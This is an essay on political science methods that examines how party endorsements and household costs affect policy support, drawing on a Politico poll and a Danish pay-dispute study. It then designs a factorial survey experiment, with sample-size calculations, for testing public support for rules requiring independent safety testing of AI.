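A conjoint experiment, in which people judge proposals whose features vary at random, can set a personal cost against a political symbol in the same question. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment did not do this, because its proposals had no household cost and no party endorsement. In October 2025 Politico and the polling firm Public First tested both features, though not for AI. The conservative outlet Newsmax (2025) reports that they showed 2,051 American adults pairs of hypothetical bills. For each bill, respondents saw a measurable effect, such as a change in taxes, jobs or grocery prices, and which politicians supported or opposed it, but not its provisions. The pollster Seb Wride said they "cut out all the substance" because once a politician has announced a policy, it can be impossible to separate support for the policy from support for the politician.

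| Voters | Who backed the bill | Monthly tax change at which they would still accept it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trump voters | Trump | Up to $65 more |
| Trump voters | Republican lawmakers, without Trump | Up to $27 more |
| Harris voters | Democrats | Up to $61 more |
| Harris voters | Trump | At least $33 less |

*Trump supporters willing to take tax hit for MAGA-endorsed policy, poll finds* (Daily Caller News Foundation, 2025) reports that the typical Trump voter would accept $780 a year in extra taxes in exchange for the president's endorsement of a bill. Harris voters would also have given up more than 1,000 new jobs in their state, or a 40-cent cut in the price of eggs, to avoid a bill that Trump supported.

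Trump voters would pay $65 for Trump's bill, and Harris voters would pay $61 for a Democratic bill. A $4 difference between two groups from one poll could easily be due to chance. Newsmax concludes that Republicans would pay almost twice as much for their side's policies as Democrats would, but it compares the $65 with the $33 Harris voters would forgo to stop Trump's bill.

Researchers usually calculate the dollar value of an endorsement by dividing its effect on support by the effect of a tax increase. Suppose that Trump's endorsement raises support for a bill by 13 points and each extra $10 in monthly taxes lowers it by 2 points. The endorsement is then worth 13 / 2 × $10, or $65. But the poll's respondents didn't pay these taxes, and a hypothetical tax probably lowers support less than a real one would. If real taxes lowered support by 4 points for each $10, the endorsement would be worth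 only $32.50.

Leaving out what the bill does probably inflated the $65 figure too. A Trump voter who knows only a bill's cost and sponsor may assume that it does something worth more than $65 to people like her. In that case she is using the endorsement as information about her interests, and the $65 doesn't purely measure loyalty. If she had been told that the bill required AI companies to have their systems tested, she would have had less to guess. Still, the experiment shows that both motives affected her choice, since the endorsement won her support and a high enough tax would have lost it.

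### When party and pay conflict

Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021), in *Party over Pocketbook?*, used a pay dispute in Denmark to test party cues on people with real money at stake. In spring 2018 the public employees' unions were demanding higher pay, and the local government employers' organisation announced that it would lock out 250,000 workers. Its chairman was from the centre-right Liberals, but a Social Democrat took over as scheduled a day after the announcement. The researchers could therefore truthfully name either party as resisting the unions.

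They surveyed 1,628 public employees who supported one of these parties or its allies, and randomly varied which party the questions named, if any. Among Social Democratic employees, agreement with the unions on a scale from 0 to 1 (full agreement) averaged 0.80 when the questions named no party, 0.84 when they named the Liberals as resisting the unions, and 0.72 when they named the Social Democrats as doing so. The effects on Liberal voters were smaller. Party cues mattered about as much among employees who expected the dispute to affect their own finances.

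Hardly any Social Democrats switched to the employers' side, though. The share who agreed with the unions completely or almost completely fell from 32% when the questions named the Liberals to 9% when they named the respondents' own party. Most of the others still supported the unions, but less strongly. An average alone would not have shown this, because a drop from 0.84 to 0.72 could also mean that a minority had switched sides.

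If American workers reacted the same way, a Democratic bookkeeper whose party opposed a law protecting her job might settle for a weaker law but would still think she needed protection. But Slothuus and Bisgaard varied only the party. All the public employees had a stake, and its size didn't depend on which question they read, so the study can't show how much pay it would have taken to cancel the effect of the party cue.

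### A test for AI safety rules

An experiment on AI could vary both. Every respondent would read about the same rule, for example that companies must have independent experts test their most powerful AI systems before releasing them. Chance would decide whether it added $15 a month to her household's bills or left them unchanged. Chance would also decide whether she read that leaders of her own party supported the rule or read nothing about parties. Researchers would ask for her party beforehand. The results would fit into one equation:

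support = a + b × cost + c × endorsement + d × (cost × endorsement)

Here "cost" is 1 for people who read about the $15 and 0 for the others, and "endorsement" is 1 for people who read that their party supports the rule and 0 for the others. The coefficients have the following meanings:

- a is support for the rule when it costs the household nothing and no party has endorsed it
- b is how much the $15 changes support when there is no endorsement
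- c is how much the endorsement changes support when there is no cost
- d is how much the endorsement changes the effect of the cost

The table shows four possible outcomes, with invented percentages for the share who support the rule.

| Result | No cost, no endorsement | Cost only | Endorsement only | Both | b | c | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the party matters | 65% | 65% | 75% | 75% | 0 | +10 | 0 |
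| Only the cost matters | 65% | 50% | 65% | 50% | −15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both matter separately | 65% | 50% | 75% | 60% | −15 | +10 | 0 |
| The party makes people accept the cost | 65% | 50% | 75% | 70% | −15 | +10 | +10 |

A strict symbolic theory predicts the first result and a strict self-interest theory the second. The Politico experiment and the Danish study both suggest that neither prediction will hold, and that b will be negative and c positive. In that case, d would be the most informative coefficient. If d is clearly positive, party leaders can persuade their supporters to accept a loss, and a president who backed a safety law could protect it from complaints about bills. If d is close to zero, the cost would reduce support for the law just as much with his backing as without it.

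Testing several monthly costs, such as $5, $15 and $30, would let researchers measure the endorsement's effect in dollars. If each extra dollar a month lowered support by one point and the endorsement raised it by ten, the endorsement would offset a cost of $10 a month. Respondents would also know what the law did, unlike in the Politico experiment.

Another version of the question could simply not mention cost. Suppose the party's endorsement raised support by 10 points in that version but by only 3 when respondents read that their bills would stay the same. Many people must then have been using the party's support as a sign that the rule wouldn't cost them much, which is closer to self-interest than to loyalty.

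Voters may also object to the $15 for sociotropic reasons, such as concern for poorer households. Researchers could test this by telling some respondents only that the rule would cost the country about $23 billion a year. That is the total if some 130 million households each pay $15 a month. If the $23 billion figure reduced support as much as the $15 figure did, respondents' concern for their own bills would be a poor explanation.

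The rule should not already be too popular. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent safety standards, which leaves little room for an endorsement to raise support. An endorsement might then raise support by 4 points when the rule is free and by 10 when it costs money, only because fewer people already supported the costly version. That difference would look like a positive d. A rule with support nearer 60%, or a scale with more than two answers, would avoid much of this problem.

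Bipartisan bills might be an easy source of true endorsements. In September 2025 Senator Hawley and a Democratic colleague, Richard Blumenthal, introduced a bill that would make developers of the most advanced AI take part in a federal testing programme. Researchers could truthfully describe that bill as Hawley's to one random group and as Blumenthal's to another. A senator's endorsement would probably have less effect than a president's, as endorsements by Republican lawmakers did in the Politico experiment.

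Adding a household cost to a proposed rule can show whether self-interest reduces support for AI regulation, but not whether self-interest produced that support. To test that, researchers would have to include versions of the rule that offer a material benefit, such as a two-year ban on replacing staff in the respondent's own occupation with AI. If this raised support among bookkeepers and translators but not among roofers, whose jobs AI hardly threatens, self-interest would be a good explanation.

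### How many people the test needs

Suppose that researchers want to be able to detect a rise in support from 60% to 65%. By convention they accept a 5% risk of finding an effect that isn't there and want an 80% chance of finding one that is. The number of people they need in each group is

n = 7.85 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

The figure 7.85 comes from those two conventions. A simple comparison of people who read about an endorsement with people who didn't would therefore need about 2,940 respondents. If half of each group also read about the cost, the same respondents would be enough to measure the average effects of both the endorsement and the cost information.

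Measuring d takes many more people because d is a difference between two differences, so its estimate includes the random error of all four groups. Detecting a d of 5 points takes about 2,900 people in each group, or 11,600 in all. With 2,000 respondents, roughly the size of the Politico poll, d would have to be about 12 points for researchers to expect to detect it. They would also need to recruit extra people to make up for independents who lean towards neither party and so have no party to follow.

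Researchers must partly guess how large an effect to plan for. Slothuus and Bisgaard cite an experiment on 48 issues in which party cues moved agreement by around 8 points on average, but by only around 3 where most people already knew the parties' positions. Few Americans know where the parties stand on AI, so an effect closer to 8 points seems more likely for now. But Tappin and Mckay (2026) point out in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* that cues vary dramatically in strength from one context to another, so a small pilot study would be a better guide than an average over other issues. If the true effect were 3 points, even the simple comparison would need about 4,100 people in each group.

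Researchers can use smaller samples if they also ask people about AI regulation before the experiment. If the earlier answers correlate at 0.7 with the later ones, they account for about half of the variation in the later answers (0.7² = 0.49), and the sample needed to measure d falls from 11,600 to about 5,900. It would be best to ask the earlier question a few weeks in advance, because people who have just given an opinion may stick to it to be consistent.
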